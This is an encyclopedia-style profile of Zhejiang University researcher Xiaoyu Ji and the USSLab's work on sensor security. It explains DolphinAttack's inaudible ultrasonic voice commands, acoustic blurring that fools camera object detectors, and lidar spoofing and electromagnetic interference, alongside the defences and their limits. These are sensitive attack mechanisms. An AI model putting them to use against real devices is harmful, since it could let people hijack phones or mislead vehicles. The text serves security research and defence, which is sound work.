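# Xiaoyu Ji: sensor and AI security research at Zhejiang University

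## Education, career and the Ubiquitous System Security Lab

Xiaoyu Ji (冀晓宇) is a professor at Zhejiang University's College of Electrical Engineering in Hangzhou, China, and leads its Ubiquitous System Security Lab (USSLab) with Wenyuan Xu. The lab studies how sound, light and electromagnetic signals can deceive the sensors in phones, cars and robots, and how designers can prevent it. Its best-known result is DolphinAttack, a 2017 demonstration that voice assistants carry out commands sent as ultrasound, which people cannot hear. The group has since studied cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) and, most recently, robots that run on large AI models.

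Almost all of this is joint work, and Ji is seldom the first author. The computer science bibliography dblp distinguishes Ji from three namesakes, at Renmin University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Purdue University. In May 2025 its entry for Ji, *Xiaoyu Ji 0001*, listed 45 journal articles and 83 conference papers. Ji is first author of two of the 74 conference papers from 2017 onwards. On many of the others Ji is a corresponding author, who is responsible for the paper and in Chinese engineering is often the supervisor of the work. Ji's own publication list, *Peer-reviewed Conference Papers and Journal Papers*, marks these with an asterisk.

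### Education and the work on wireless networks

Ji received a bachelor's degree from Zhejiang University in 2010. Two design papers from that year carry Ji's name, including one about shoes that turn music into vibration for dancers with impaired hearing. Ji's doctorate, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was on wireless networks. The university's 2014 notice for the thesis proposal, *Understanding and Resolving Wireless Collision with PHY Techniques*, lists Yunhao Liu and Ke Yi as supervisors. The notice for the thesis defence, held on 24 June 2015, lists only Yi.

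Ji's thesis is about packet collisions in wireless networks. Devices on these networks share one channel, so when two transmit at once, their packets overlap at the receiver, which may be unable to read either. Retransmitting takes time and battery power. Ji sorted the possible responses into four stages: avoiding collisions, tolerating them, cancelling them out, and using them.

*Voice over the Dins*, a 2013 paper with Ji as first author, deals with the second stage. Most protocols avoid collisions by making each device wait a random time before it transmits, which leaves the channel idle. Ji, He and colleagues instead started from the capture effect, in which a receiver can often decode the stronger of two overlapping packets. On small sensor radios, they found that the stronger packet gets through if it arrives within 160 microseconds of the weaker one, which is how long the opening part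 of a packet lasts. If it comes later, the receiver has already locked on to the weaker packet and loses both. Reception stayed high with up to four simultaneous senders and fell almost to zero with more than seven.

Their protocol, Coco, lines up the senders and limits how many transmit at once. For the first, the receiver broadcasts a short acknowledgement, and every device with data to send takes the end of that message as its starting signal. In tests the devices started within about 100 nanoseconds of a reference sender, far inside the limit. For the second, each device transmits with a probability p, which the receiver chooses and sends out with the acknowledgement. If N devices are waiting, an ordinary protocol delivers a packet only when exactly one of them transmits, and the probability of that is

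N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1)

Coco can also succeed when several transmit together, so the probability becomes a sum over every possible number k of simultaneous senders, from 1 to N:

Σ (N choose k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N−k) · C(k)

Here C(k) is the chance that the receiver can decode one packet out of k that overlap. The best p depends on N, which the receiver does not know. However, Ji and colleagues found in simulations that when p is at its best value, collisions ruin about 1.1% of the time slots, and this share barely changes between three devices and twenty. The receiver therefore only has to count ruined slots to adjust p. It lowers p if the share is too high and raises it if too low, halving the search range each time. When the number of senders jumped from 1 to 20, p settled in about 1.7 seconds.

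With 20 senders and one receiver, Coco kept the channel in successful use about 90% of the time in the laboratory, in a hall and outdoors. Ji and colleagues' main reported result is an improvement of at least 20% "in general cases" over existing protocols. In their detailed comparison with two random-waiting schemes, the improvement ranged from about 10% to about 50%, depending on packet length and whether all the devices could receive one another's signals. They also concede that the advantage may shrink in sparse networks or under light traffic, where random waiting is simple and wastes little.

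After the doctorate, Ji held a research post at Huawei in Hong Kong, then returned to Zhejiang University in December 2016. The university's newsroom article *Hidden spy cameras have “nowhere to hide”* (2022) lists Ji as an associate professor, so Ji probably became a full professor after April 2022.

### The change of subject

Ji already had some experience with security by 2016. ToAuth, a 2014 paper with Weixi Gu as first author, is about smartphones that authenticate each other at close range. MagAttack, a short 2016 paper with Zhuangdi Zhu as first author, describes using a phone to detect which application another device is running, from outside that device. These were exceptions among Ji's papers on routing, scheduling and channel access.

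After returning, Ji took about two years to shift mainly to security research. The 2017 and 2018 publications still include work on sensor networks for the intertidal zone and on communication in electricity grids, alongside DolphinAttack and the first papers on hidden cameras. By 2019 most are about security. The capture effect concerns how a radio receiver handles overlapping waves before any software reads a packet, and the security papers study the same early stage in microphones, cameras and touchscreens.

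A sensor turns a physical quantity such as sound, light or motion into an electrical signal. In a microphone, sound moves a thin membrane, and a circuit converts the movement into a voltage and amplifies it. Another component samples the voltage many thousands of times a second and records each sample as a number. A speech recogniser receives only these numbers and usually has no independent way to check whether they match the sound in the air.

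An out-of-band vulnerability is a flaw that lets a sensor respond to, or leak, physical signals outside those it was designed to handle. For example, wiring can pick up radio waves like an aerial, and the tiny moving mass inside a motion sensor can resonate with a loud tone. A camera's electronics can also leak information through the faint electromagnetic emissions they give off while carrying a picture. EM Eye, a 2024 paper with Yan Long as first author and Ji and Xu among the co-authors, examined to what extent someone nearby could use these emissions to spy on what the camera sees.

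Signal injection means sending a sensor a physical signal that makes it produce a false reading. GhostTouch, a 2022 paper with Kai Wang as first author and Ji as corresponding author, made touchscreens register touches when nobody had touched them. Encryption and passwords do not help against this, because the reading is already false when it becomes data. Injection and out-of-band flaws often occur together, but they are separate ideas. Firing laser pulses into a lidar is injection, but it is not out-of-band, because a lidar is built to receive laser light.

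Ji also teaches this material. The slides for one lecture in a course on Internet of Things security, *专题2：人工智能安全* ("Topic 2: AI security"), cover poisoned training data, inputs altered to cause a model to make errors, model theft, and the security of large models.

### The lab and its people

USSLab describes its main interest as the security of embedded systems and the Internet of Things, computers built into other objects and connected to a network. Xu directs the lab, and news items from the university and the lab name Xu and Ji together as leaders of its projects.

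Xu was already researching the analog side of devices, the part that handles continuous voltages before they become digital data. Xu describes having "a particular interest in diving into the analog world", received an early-career award from the US National Science Foundation in 2009, and earned a place in Tesla's hall of fame for security researchers in 2014 and 2016 for analysing the company's cars. Xu also co-authored WALNUT, an April 2017 paper with Timothy Trippel as first author, which used sound to corrupt the readings of accelerometers, the chips that measure movement. Ji was not involved. WALNUT came out some months before DolphinAttack, so Xu seems to have brought the idea of attacking a sensor through its physics to the partnership, while Ji brought training in signals and wireless protocols.

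Four of the lab's doctoral students and graduates recur through the papers:

- Guoming Zhang is first author of DolphinAttack and of EarArray, a 2021 defence against it.
- Chen Yan is second author of DolphinAttack and later led papers on traffic-light recognition and voice-assistant security. Yan won the 2021 doctoral dissertation award of the Association for Computing Machinery's China council, which gives at most two a year.
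- Yushi Cheng is first author of DeWiCam, the hidden-camera detector, and of a method for identifying individual computers by the magnetic signals of their processors. In 2021 Cheng won a place in a national programme that supports 400 postdoctoral researchers a year.
- Xinfeng Li has led much of the more recent work on speech. Li is also first author of two 2024 papers further from sensors: SafeGen, which reduces sexually explicit output from image generators, and SafeEar, which detects faked audio without exposing what the speaker said.

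Outside the lab, the longest-running partnership is with Yi-Chao Chen and Guangtao Xue of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Chen co-authored the 2016 MagAttack paper. Much of the joint work concerns magnetic signals, beginning with MagneComm in 2017, which sends data over a short distance to a phone's magnetometer, or compass chip. They have also worked on making QR codes harder to copy or fake.

Kevin Fu of Northeastern University and Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi of the Technical University of Darmstadt both wrote papers with Xu before writing any with Ji. Fu co-authored WALNUT. In 2018, Fu, Xu and Chen Yan examined whether interfering ultrasound sources could explain the sounds that American diplomats had reported hearing in Cuba. Fu has worked with Ji on cameras and on electromagnetic interference with keyboards. Sadeghi's papers with Ji, including GhostTouch, are about touchscreens.

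### Awards, and a detector for hidden cameras

Four papers with Ji as a co-author have won best-paper awards, and Zhejiang University honoured the DolphinAttack project separately.

| Award | Work | First author | Ji's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best paper, TrustCom 2014 | ToAuth | Weixi Gu | Fourth of five authors |
| Best paper, CCS 2017 | DolphinAttack | Guoming Zhang | Corresponding author, with Xu |
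| Zhejiang University's ten academic advances of 2017 | The DolphinAttack project | – | Project leader, with Xu |
| Best paper, AsiaCCS 2018 | DeWiCam | Yushi Cheng | Corresponding author |
| Best paper, QShine 2019 | UltraComm | Guoming Zhang | Corresponding author |

CCS, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on computer and communications security, is one of the main venues in the field, and AsiaCCS is its Asian counterpart. Several papers shared each award, with USSLab giving the ratios as 5 in 115 at CCS and 3 in 60 at AsiaCCS. The evidence for the TrustCom award is Ji's own list, since dblp does not include ToAuth in its entry. UltraComm sends data to ordinary devices as inaudible sound, using the same property of microphone circuits that DolphinAttack exploits to send them inaudible commands.

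In 2017, Cheng, Ji and others showed in *HomeSpy* that the encrypted traffic of a home security camera can reveal whether anyone is in. *DeWiCam* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of leak to detect wireless cameras hidden in hotel rooms or rented flats. The user's phone cannot read a camera's encrypted packets, but it can see how long they are, and video from a wireless camera produces a characteristic mix of lengths. The user walks about to learn whether the camera is in the same room, because movement in the picture gives the camera more to encode and so increases its traffic. In tests on 20 camera models, the app found cameras with 99% accuracy within 2.7 seconds. OPPO later installed it on its Find X5 phone, where Zhejiang University puts the accuracy at 96.6%. The method depends on radio traffic, so it cannot detect a camera that only records to a memory card. It also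 does not show where in the room the camera is. *LocCams*, by Gu, Chen and colleagues, addressed this problem by both detecting and locating cameras using only an ordinary device such as a phone.

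## Inaudible commands to voice assistants, and defences against them

By 2017, researchers had already controlled voice assistants with garbled sounds that people could hear but not understand. Hearing these sounds might still make people suspicious. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) asked whether a command could be completely inaudible to people and still work. Guoming Zhang and Chen Yan are joint first authors, Ji and Xu are corresponding authors, and Tianchen Zhang and Taimin Zhang are the other co-authors.

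DolphinAttack works because the microphone's own circuit turns ultrasound back into ordinary speech before the device filters out high frequencies. Manufacturers design audio circuits to remove anything above about 20 kHz because people cannot hear it. Without the conversion, even if some ultrasound got past the filter, a speech recogniser would not find anything in it that resembled a human voice.

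### Why microphones respond to ultrasound

Between a microphone's amplifier and the component that samples the voltage is a low-pass filter, which removes frequencies above roughly 20 kHz. Ideally, the output of the microphone and amplifier would be exactly proportional to the input. Real circuits have some nonlinearity, meaning that the output is not quite proportional to the input and contains frequencies that the input did not. Zhang and colleagues model this as

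output = A·s + B·s²

where s is the incoming signal, A is the ordinary amplification and B is the strength of the unwanted squared term.

Suppose that two ultrasonic tones arrive together, one at 25 kHz and one at 23 kHz. The term A·s reproduces them at the same frequencies. The term B·s² multiplies the tones by themselves and by each other, and multiplying two waves produces new waves at the sum and the difference of their frequencies:

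2 · cos(a) · cos(b) = cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)

Squaring therefore creates tones at 50, 48 and 46 kHz, and one at 25 − 23 = 2 kHz. The filter removes everything at 23 kHz and above but lets the 2 kHz tone through because it is well within the range of speech, so the recording contains a clear tone that nobody in the room could have heard.

A spoken command is a mixture of many tones, and the same thing happens to all of them. If m is the command and the attacker makes the strength of an ultrasonic tone rise and fall with it, then squaring and filtering leave

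(B/2) · (1 + 2m + m²)

The 1 is a constant and makes no sound, 2m is the command, and m² is distortion. Some later defences look for such distortion. The squaring also helps explain the attack's short range, because if the ultrasound reaching the microphone is half as strong, the recovered command is only a quarter as strong.

Engineers already knew that amplifiers behave like this, but Zhang and colleagues did not know whether microphones did too. They tested the two common types of microphone, taking the signal before it reached the amplifier, and found the hidden tone in the output of both. They then used the word "Hey" to check whether speech survived the process. Speech recognisers usually work when the score on a standard measure of distortion is below 8. The word scored 3.1 when a phone played it aloud and 7.6 when it arrived as ultrasound.

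### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 types of device and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa, Cortana, Samsung's S Voice and Huawei's HiVoice. The commands included calling a phone number, starting a FaceTime video call, opening a website and switching on airplane mode. They also sent "Open the back door" to an Amazon Echo and a navigation command to an Audi Q3. They counted a command as successful only if the device recognised every word.

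Nearly all of the devices accepted the commands, but the distances varied widely. In the table, the wake phrase activates the assistant, such as "Hey Siri". The researchers activated the assistant by hand before testing the control commands.

| Device | Maximum distance, control command | Maximum distance, wake phrase |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
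| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 tablet | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| ThinkPad T440p laptop | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Honor 7 | 13 cm | 14 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | Not applicable |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Failed | 2 cm |

Only the iPhone 4s, the Echo and the Apple Watch responded from more than a metre away. Results varied widely among phones running Siri but were similar for two iPhones of the same model, which suggests that the microphone and its circuit matter more than the speech software. The paper says the commands worked on all the tested hardware, but its results include a failure for control commands on the iPhone 6 Plus.

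The language of the commands made little difference. On an Apple Watch 20 cm away, three commands in English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish had average success rates of 96% to 100%. Noise mattered more, especially for longer commands. With recorded office noise, the watch recognised both "Hey Siri" and "Turn on airplane mode" every time. "Turn on airplane mode" succeeded 80% of the time with café noise and only 30% with street noise, although "Hey Siri" still worked in 90% of attempts with street noise.

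An attacker outside the laboratory would face further obstacles. The longest distances came from bench equipment pointed directly at the device, and a portable version reached only 27 cm. The best signal differed between device models, so the attacker would have to study the target's hardware beforehand. Siri also checks that the wake phrase comes from the device's owner, but when the researchers trained it on one synthetic voice and tried 89 others, 35 of them (39%) activated it. The Echo accepted its wake word from anyone. The owner might also notice the screen light up or hear the assistant reply.

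An attacker could still do serious harm with an unattended device, using a silent command to place a call and listen to the room, or to send messages in the owner's name. USSLab's *DolphinAttack* page lists coverage of the study by WIRED, the BBC and MIT Technology Review.

### Independent work and longer ranges

Researchers outside USSLab also found this flaw. In June 2017, shortly before DolphinAttack appeared, Nirupam Roy and colleagues published BackDoor, which used microphone nonlinearity to send data inaudibly and to jam microphones used for spying, but not to send spoken commands. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017), from Princeton University, independently demonstrated spoken commands and also attributed the effect to microphone nonlinearity. The commands worked 50 times out of 50 on an Android phone 3 metres away, and 40 times out of 50 on an Amazon Echo 2 metres away.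 These distances were longer than in the DolphinAttack tests, although the equipment and most of the devices were different.

Attack range grows more slowly than speaker power. When Song and Mittal increased the power of their speaker by a factor of 2.6, the range grew by a factor of only about 1.6. Later researchers therefore changed how the sound travels. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these attacks. LipRead used an array of speakers to reach 7.62 metres, but still needed a clear path to the device. SurfingAttack sent the ultrasound through a tabletop, so objects on the table did not block it. A related attack, Light Commands, replaced sound with a laser beam and worked from 110 metres, but also needed a clear line of sight.

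Zhang and colleagues had also suggested in 2017 that an online video could play the commands through the victim's own speaker. In 2023, Guenevere Chen and Shouhuai Xu presented NUIT, a remote attack of this kind that uses near-ultrasonic sound. It affects Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana, according to UCCS Communique's *Uncovering the unheard*. Using the victim's speaker removes one of the main limits on the 2017 attack, because the attacker no longer has to be nearby.

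### Defences in hardware

The most direct remedy is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues recommended this in 2017 and cited the iPhone 6 Plus, which resisted their commands well, as evidence that it was possible. They also proposed adding a circuit to existing microphone designs that would detect a voice signal carried on ultrasound, recover the command, and subtract it from the recording. Ordinary speech would be unaffected because it has no matching ultrasonic signal. They did not build or test this circuit.

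Both ideas require the manufacturer to change the hardware, so they would not protect devices already sold. *MetaGuardian* (2025) says that changing commercial microphones and adding external filters both have "practical challenges", and instead proposes acoustic metamaterials, structures engineered to control sound. Ji has continued to argue for building protection into sensors.

### Defences that examine the recording

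The third proposal in the 2017 paper was a classifier, a program that learns to sort recordings into two groups. Recovered commands differed from normal recordings between 500 and 1,000 Hz, so the researchers trained the classifier on 15 features of the sound. It correctly sorted all 14 test samples, seven of them attacks and seven normal. This is very little evidence, because a detector that caught only 65% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all seven. The samples were also all the same phrase, "Hey Siri", spoken by synthetic voices from two companies.

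Four years later, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021) reported a more basic problem in *EarArray*: the traces left by nonlinearity vary between microphones. One of another detector's main features worked on a Samsung phone but not on two iPhones. A skilled attacker could also remove such traces from the signal.

EarArray, for which Ji and Xu are again the corresponding authors, relies instead on how sound travels. Ultrasound weakens faster in air than audible sound and bends less easily around objects. A 500 Hz sound has a wavelength of about 70 cm, so it bends around a smart speaker and reaches every side with similar strength. At 25 kHz the wavelength is about 1.4 cm, and the speaker's body blocks much of the sound. The microphones facing the attacker therefore record the hidden command much more strongly than those on the far side.

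The system keeps only the frequencies used in speech and measures how strong the command is at each microphone. It calculates how much the strengths vary and how similar the two most different recordings are. A classifier uses these figures to decide whether the command arrived as ultrasound. If it did, the microphone with the strongest signal indicates the attacker's direction to within a quarter of a circle.

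Zhang and colleagues built a cylinder with five microphones to represent a smart speaker and a flat box with three to represent a phone. They used commands from 25 volunteers and synthetic speech. The cylinder detected about 99% of attacks accurately at distances of up to 3 metres, and the phone prototype's accuracy stayed above 96.8%. The paper's headline accuracy for finding an attack's direction, 97.89%, is for the worst of the four quarters. The other three scored 100%. Detection was weakest when two sources played the command at once and evened out the sound around the device. In the worst such case, EarArray caught 85.7% of attacks.

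A manufacturer might not have to add parts to use EarArray, but the device needs at least three microphones, preferably facing different ways. Some products the researchers surveyed had only two, and popular smart speakers had all of theirs on the top surface, unlike the prototype. Commercial devices also did not let the researchers record from each microphone separately, which is why they had to build prototypes. In practice, the manufacturer would have to install EarArray or give other developers access to those separate recordings.

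In *Learning Normality is Enough* (2023), Xinfeng Li, Ji and colleagues returned to analysing a single recording, but without training their detector on attacks. They reasoned that attacks look different on every device, while normal speech has similar patterns everywhere. Their system, NormDetect, learns a set of these normal patterns, then rebuilds each new recording by replacing every part with the closest pattern it has learned. This changes an attack noticeably more than it changes normal speech, so the system can detect attacks by the size of the change.

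The test was far larger than the one in 2017, with 383,320 samples from 24 devices. The average equal error rate, at which the share of attacks missed equals the share of normal recordings wrongly flagged, was 2.23%. NormDetect needs no new hardware, so a manufacturer could add it to existing products in a software update.

However, a false alarm rate of 2.23% could be a problem in daily use. If a household gives its smart speaker 20 commands a day, about three genuine commands a week would be blocked. Since real attacks are presumably very rare, nearly every alarm would be false. The manufacturer could make NormDetect less sensitive, but the system would then miss more attacks. The objection in the EarArray paper also applies to NormDetect in principle, because an attacker might be able to shape the signal so that the recovered command looks more like normal speech. An average over 24 devices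 can also hide poor results on a few of them.

### Are current devices still vulnerable?

Tests of later products are the best evidence of how manufacturers have responded, and they show that at least some recent phones still turn ultrasound into speech and act on it. Liu and colleagues, who are not part of USSLab, tested six phones, including the iPhone 13 and two models from 2024, the Samsung Galaxy S24 and the Huawei Mate X6. Their attack sends ultrasound through a table and corrects for the way solid materials distort it. The median success rate was above 89.8% for activating the assistant and above 82.8% for carrying out a command.

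The attack needs a transmitter hidden under the table and a recording of the owner's voice, which the researchers used to imitate the owner. Liu and colleagues also tried DolphinAttack through the air at 50 cm and found that objects on the table interfered with it, especially larger ones. They did not test smart speakers.

In 2023, six years after DolphinAttack, researchers were still asking manufacturers for the same hardware change. Chen, one of the researchers behind NUIT, is quoted in Dark Reading's *Hey, Siri* as saying that the flaw is in the design of the microphone, "which the manufacturer would need to address".

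Liu and colleagues also propose a defence in which the phone's own speaker constantly plays a quiet 18 kHz signal. During an attack, the microphone's nonlinearity mixes this signal into the recovered command and makes it unintelligible. In tests at 50 cm, the method blocked more than 98% of attempts with each of three attacks, including DolphinAttack, and normal commands still worked. One drawback is that children can hear 18 kHz, which is why Zhang and colleagues avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz in 2017. The EarArray paper also objects to defences that constantly emit ultrasound, citing possible effects on people's health and on pets.

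### Protecting the speaker's identity and words

More recent work from the lab deals with what a recording reveals about the speaker. Every voice has features that can identify its owner, and people expose them whenever they upload a recording or join an online call. MicPro, a 2023 paper with Shilin Xiao as first author and Ji as second, describes a method that removes much of this information inside the microphone module, before any app receives the sound.

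According to USSLab's *MicPro* page, the module alters a voice's formants, the frequencies that the vocal tract strengthens. These differ between people because they depend on the shape of the throat and mouth. A microphone module has little computing power, so MicPro makes the change within a compression method that phone calls already use. The researchers searched for settings that hide the speaker's identity while keeping the words clear to people and to speech recognisers. MicPro is meant to make speaker-verification systems fail, and against leading ones it produced an equal error rate 5 to 10% higher than earlier signal-processing methods did, with similar speech quality. An assistant could probably no longer reliably check that a wake phrase came from its owner, a check that stopped most of the synthetic voices in the DolphinAttack tests.

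Most detectors of faked speech need the full recording, which is a problem if the conversation is confidential. Xinfeng Li's *SafeEar* (2024) describes a model that separates what a person says from how it sounds, and passes only features such as rhythm and tone of voice to the detector. The detector's lowest equal error rate across four standard collections of real and faked speech was 2.02%. When the researchers tried to recover the words from what the detector receives, the word error rate was above 93.93% in all five languages they tested, so they could recover very little of the conversation.

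## False readings from cameras and lidar

Sound can also distort a camera's picture, even though the image sensor responds only to light. Many cameras steady the picture using an accelerometer and a gyroscope, which measures rotation, and sound can disturb both. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used this flaw against object detectors, programs that find and label things in a picture. The right sound could make a detector miss a car or report one that was not there. Ji is the first author, Xu is the corresponding author, and Kevin Fu, then at the University of Michigan, is the last of the seven authors.

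### How sound blurs a picture

A picture blurs if the camera moves during the exposure. An image stabiliser measures the movement and shifts the lens, the image sensor or the digital picture the opposite way. Its motion chip measures movement by how far a tiny mass inside it shifts. A tone that makes the mass resonate can therefore make the chip register movement while the camera is still. The stabiliser then corrects for this false movement and blurs the picture.

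Ji and colleagues worked out how much blur a given false reading would cause. If the chip reports a constant sideways acceleration a during an exposure of length T, the stabiliser makes a correction of ½ · a · T². In the picture, this becomes a smear of length

L = (f / u) · ½ · a · T²

where f is the focal length of the lens and u is the distance to the object. Doubling the exposure time therefore makes the smear four times as long, and nearby objects smear more than distant ones. A false reading of rotation turns the picture around a point, and a false reading of forward or backward movement smears it outwards from the centre or inwards. Each pixel ends up as the average of everything that passed over it during the exposure.

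This averaging changes the outlines, sizes and colours that detectors rely on. The blurred picture is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model makes an error. Ji and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the detector's labels and confidence scores but not its inner workings, and could study another camera of the same model. A search program tried different blurs and used the scores to find those that caused the error the attacker wanted.

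The detector can make three kinds of error. It can miss a real object. In one example, a slight horizontal blur lowered its confidence in a car from 0.997 to 0.919, and a stronger blur made it miss the car. It can also detect an object that isn't there, such as a person in a part of the picture where it had previously found nothing. Finally, it can mislabel a real object. Different blurs made it label a car as a bus, a bottle and a person.

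### Results in simulation and in a car

In simulation, the researchers blurred 400 images from two road-scene datasets and ran five detectors on them, including one from Baidu's Apollo self-driving software. They then tested real sound on a Samsung S20 phone mounted in a moving Audi Q3.

| Error | Simulation, broad goal | Simulation, one chosen result | Phone in a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object hidden | Not applicable | 100% | 98.3% |
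| Object invented | 87.9% | 16.6–46.2% | 43.7% |
| Object relabelled | 95.1% | 16.6–34.1% | 43.1% |

The broad goal for inventing an object was to make the detector report any of six things that matter to a driver: a person, car, truck, bus, traffic light or stop sign. For relabelling, it was to make the detector label one of these as something irrelevant, or the reverse. The paper attributes the two broad averages to all five detectors, but they match the results of the four academic ones alone. Apollo's detector was harder to mislead about labels, with blur making it give an object any wrong label in 67% to 73% of attempts, compared with more than 91% for each of the others.

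Hiding an object is easiest because the attacker only needs enough blur. Making a particular object appear is much harder, and success depends on the object. The simulated attack produced a false car in 57.5% to 90.5% of attempts, but a false stop sign in only 0.5% to 16.5%.

The percentages for the moving car are less certain than they look because they are shares of frames from only 12 five-second videos. Ji and colleagues recorded one video for each type of error in each of four places. The 43.7% for invented objects is an average of four videos, ranging from 17.1% for a truck in a city lane to 75.7% for a bus at a crossroads. The team analysed the frames with Faster R-CNN, one of the two detectors that were easiest to mislead in the simulation.

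The test conditions favoured the attacker too. The speaker was inside the car, about 10 cm from the phone, and the car travelled at 20 to 30 km/h. Before each attack, the researchers photographed the scene and had a remote server calculate a suitable blur. No driving software acted on the results. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a self-driving car's built-in cameras, and write that "it's not clear what products today are at risk". *There are ghosts in your machine*, a Northeastern University article about Fu's work there, is less careful and credits him with having figured out how to make self-driving cars hallucinate.

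Later work suggests that a camera without a stabiliser is also vulnerable, though less so. In *Giving AI a Headache* (2026), Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues used low-pitched sound to shake a webcam with no stabiliser, probably by moving its lightweight autofocus lens. At the worst frequencies, the detection rate fell by nearly 10%. The researchers, most of them at Los Alamos National Laboratory, chose low frequencies because they travel further than ultrasound, but they fixed the webcam to the speaker, so they did not test whether the attack works at a distance.

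Ji and colleagues suggest several defences but did not test them. A manufacturer could shield the motion chips from sound, filter their signals better, or add a microphone to detect an attack. A second stabiliser that uses only the picture could remove some of the false blur. Developers could train detectors on blurred pictures, although the detectors might then be less accurate on other pictures. Ji and colleagues also suggest combining the camera with other sensors, such as radar and lidar.

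### False objects in lidar readings

A lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse's trip to an object and back. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so a reflection that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from an object 30 metres away. The lidar repeats this measurement in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional map made of points. A detector then draws boxes around groups of points that resemble cars or people.

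An attacker can add false points by sending laser pulses that the lidar registers as reflections. The timing has to be exact, because the lidar calculates each point's position from when the pulse arrives and where it is scanning at that moment. Many attacks designed on a computer may therefore fail in practice. In an earlier workshop paper, Yang, Cheng and colleagues, including Ji, warned that researchers often edited point clouds digitally without considering how a lidar works, producing points that a real lidar could not register.

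*PLA-LiDAR* (2023), with Zizhi Jin as first author and Ji as second, describes a physical version of the attack. The researchers built a device that measures the lidar's scanning cycle and times its own pulses to match. It could add up to 4,200 points, 20 times as many as in earlier work, and arrange them in a chosen shape. The researchers report that the attacks worked against two commercial lidars and three detection models.

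They created false objects in two ways. In the first, they recorded the points from a real object and replayed them to the target. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), this requires a lidar of the same model as the target but no knowledge of the detection software. In the second, they used a program to design a smaller set of points that the software would still detect as an object.

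The attack can also hide an object by adding points near it. A detector proposes many boxes that may contain objects and keeps those with high enough scores. Well-placed false points lower the scores of the boxes around a real car until the detector discards them all. The researchers tested this method and a simpler one that does not optimise the points.

Newer lidars are better protected against false objects. Brian Bell, in an article for the University of California, describes tests in which researchers at UC Irvine and Keio University in Japan could inject a chosen pattern only into first-generation lidars. Later models vary the timing of their pulses and give them a "fingerprint" to reject pulses from elsewhere. However, the researchers could still hide five real cars from a newer lidar. Hiding an object is arguably more dangerous because it can cause a collision, whereas a false object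 may cause needless braking.

### Would a second kind of sensor help?

A common reply to these attacks is that a self-driving car has several kinds of sensor, so it should notice the conflict if the lidar shows an empty road while the camera shows a truck. Poltergeist also recommends combining sensors, because an attacker would then have to deceive several at once.

The group later examined this reply in *Unity is Strength?* (2024), with Jin again as first author and Ji as sixth of seven. The paper presents a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. Unlike earlier benchmarks, it includes the effects of deliberate attacks on sensors, with five types of attack on lidar and six on cameras. The researchers ran it on seven models that combine sensors and five that use only one, to find out whether combining sensors helps and how much the model's design matters.

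Other studies show that an attacker may need to deceive only one sensor to fool a model that combines lidar and camera data. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2024) added a small number of false lidar points above a car. The model no longer detected the car, although the camera image was unchanged. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, found that most combined models fail when the lidar data is disrupted. *Fusion Is Not Enough* describes attacks on combined models through the camera alone.

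These results are less surprising given that a combined model merges the data from both sensors into a single set of boxes, without necessarily checking whether the sensors agree. If the model has learned to rely mainly on lidar, a clear camera image of a car may not outweigh false lidar points.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2022) reports that training a model on examples of attacks on one sensor made it more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Training against attacks on both sensors at once reduced this problem but did not make the model much more robust overall.

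A separate check for disagreement between sensors seems more promising, but the car would still need a way to choose which sensor to use. Lidar and camera readings can also disagree without an attack, for example because of glare or heavy rain. If the car brakes at every disagreement, an attacker can stop it by disturbing a single sensor.

### How far the results apply to moving vehicles

Attacking a passing car is harder than attacking a sensor in a laboratory. In the Poltergeist test, the phone and the speaker moved together, so the distance between them stayed the same. An attacker at the roadside would have to aim at a small target as it drove past. The researchers measured how the attack weakened with distance, but only up to 1.2 metres. An attacker could avoid this problem by hiding a speaker in the car or hacking one already there, but would need access to the car.

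Laser light travels much further, but the attacker has to keep it aimed at the lidar. According to *Navigating Threats*, Jin and colleagues also tested whether PLA-LiDAR would work on a moving vehicle, with the attacker in another vehicle. In *L-HAWK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) doubt that attackers would approach a speeding car. Their attack uses a distant laser to activate a pattern that the attacker has already placed in the scene.

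A car processes many camera frames a second, so one mistake may not affect how it drives. Software that tracks objects over time could ignore a truck that appears in 17% of frames, but would have more trouble with a pedestrian who disappears from 98% of them. Ji and colleagues designed their blurs for single frames and say that a more effective continuous attack needs further work. The evidence is therefore stronger for hiding objects, and for attackers who can get close to the sensor, than for making a passing car react to a particular false object.

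### Electromagnetic interference and compromised image processing

Defences that recognise false laser pulses may not stop an attack that uses no light. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses electromagnetic interference to disturb a lidar's internal electronics. The interference can affect the circuit that receives reflections, the parts that steer the beam, and the sensors that monitor the device. The researchers could disturb the points the lidar measured, add false ones, remove real ones, or switch the lidar off. They demonstrated the attack in simulations and physical experiments on five commercial lidars. Manufacturers already test lidars for electromagnetic interference, but the researchers found that even strict testing does not rule out this attack. Ji is fifth of the six authors.

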